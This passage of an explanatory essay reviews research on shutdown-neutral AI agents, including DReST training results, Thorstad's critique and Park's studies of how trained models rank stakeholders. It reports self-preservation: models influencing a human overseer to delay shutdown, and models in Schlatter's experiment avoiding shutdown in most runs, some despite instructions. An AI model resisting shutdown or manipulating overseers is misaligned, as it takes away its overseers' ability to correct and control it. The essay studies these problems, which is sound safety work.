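Delaying shutdown has the higher expected score, but it scores one point lower whether shutdown comes early or late. If we treat the scores for early and late shutdown as two standards, like Nora's pay and free time, leaving shutdown alone Pareto-dominates delaying it. The test is close in structure to a rule against dominated options, although it compares possible futures rather than people. The models had trained only on questions that involved no chance, so this kind of problem was new to them.

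Across 500 such questions, DReST training lowered the average probability of influencing shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For each model, influencing shutdown was the most likely answer to more than half of the questions before training and to less than 1% afterwards. That is a large effect, but a model that picks its answers according to the post-training probabilities would still give something up to delay its shutdown at those rates. In the earlier experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, delaying shutdown meant influencing a human overseer. The DReST model did this in 47% of 100 questions, compared with 91% for the ordinary model.

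In some further tests of the trained models, influencing shutdown gave a better score whether shutdown came early or late, so a neutral agent should have chosen it. Qwen favoured it, as intended, but Llama still tended to avoid it, apparently because it had learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general, even when that meant choosing a dominated option. This may be harmless in practice, but training did not produce quite the preferences that the theory describes.

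Neutrality also doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents. According to a comment published with the revised version, a neutral agent would do this if it looked good enough regardless of the agent's own lifespan. Exact copies would be neutral too, and the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents give up too much. He compares them to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because, whether they end up in jail or stay free, they would rather not have paid. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as a neutral agent takes the length of its life as given and ignores what it could gain by extending it.

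This loss has no upper limit. With coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4, while one that chooses the length at random collects 3 on average. If the larger coin is worth 100, they collect 100 and an average of 51. Both agents get perfect usefulness scores, because the measure compares each run only with other runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. They cite, but have not yet tested, Thornley's argument that a neutral agent can still be useful in the ordinary sense because it will act like an agent that is sure it can't affect when it gets shut down.

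How much is lost through an agent's neutrality depends on who else can keep it running. In the grid, only the agent can press the button, so by staying neutral it gives up the larger coin. A company that likes an agent's work can usually leave it switched on, so the company loses little if the agent makes no effort to stay on. The loss would be greater where the agent has to keep itself running to finish a job, for example by recharging its battery before a long rescue.

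Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks of Thornley's proposal. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to accept shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Clearer instructions reduced it further, so they may be a remedy with fewer drawbacks, at least for models like these doing harmless tasks. Thornley's proposal is meant for more capable agents that might have bad aims and ignore instructions, and this experiment provides little evidence about them.

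### Habits from training

A language model will also choose when nobody has given it a rule for choosing. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, asked two versions of Llama-3.1-8B to rank five groups in each of eight business decisions. The base model had learned only to predict text, while the other version had received further training to follow instructions and meet its developer's standards. In one scenario, a firm must cut costs. Shareholders want deep cuts, employees want no layoffs, customers want good service, communities want to keep local jobs, and a fifth group wants to keep the sustainability programmes. Park presented all five requests as legitimate and collected 50 rankings per scenario from each model.

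| | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Average rank of shareholders | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Average rank of customers | 2.88 | 1.88 |

Further training changed which group came first but hardly made the rankings more even. Park gave each group 5 points for first place, 4 for second and so on, converted the points into shares of the total, and added up how far each of the five shares was from one-fifth. The result was 0.316 for the base model and 0.300 after further training, so neither version was neutral between the groups.

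The models ranked groups of people rather than outcomes, with no baseline, so this is not a test of a Pareto rule. We also can't infer from a ranking what a model would do with a budget, and Park studied only one pair of models in this way. But the result is relevant when a rule leaves several options open. If a firm told an agent only to avoid making any group worse off, habits like these could determine who benefited.

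Park's other experiment shows how uniform a model's choices can be. He wrote 20 business dilemmas with two options each, one of them closer to the values that developers train into their models. In one dilemma, tests of a food product show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Park asked each question 50 times. The base Llama model chose the option closer to developers' values 49% of the time on average, and the version with further training chose it 89% of the time. Two small commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each chose it in all 1,000 answers, so the entropy formula would give them a neutrality score of 0.

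For each dilemma in which a model had initially favoured the developers' option, Park then tried three kinds of pressure towards the other option, such as a warning that the company would soon go bankrupt. He counted how often the model's majority answer changed.

| Model | Majority answer changed |
|---|---|
| Llama, base | 20 of 30 cases |
| Llama, further training | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
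| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

The more consistent a model's initial answers were, the harder they were to change. For the Llama model with further training, at least one kind of pressure reversed the answer in two of the four dilemmas where its initial answers were most divided, but in none of the seven where all 50 had agreed. GPT-5 mini never changed its majority answer on physical safety or honesty, but it did in seven of nine cases about the welfare of third parties.

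Uniform answers can be correct. If the food company should stop production, as many people would say, then a model that always gives that answer is right every time. Uniformity is more worrying when several options are acceptable and benefit different people. Human managers facing the same decision will often pick differently, whereas thousands of firms may use the same model and so make the same choice.

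Suppose many towns each have an Ana, a Ben and a Cleo, and each town asks the same agent to choose between A, B and C. If the agent always chooses A, every Ana gains 5 points and no Ben or Cleo gains anything, even though the agent doesn't break the no-worse-off rule in any town. If it chooses at random with equal chances, each Ana and each Cleo gains 2 points on average and each Ben gains a third of a point. If it always chooses B, its choices are just as uniform as if it always chose A, but everyone gains 1 point.
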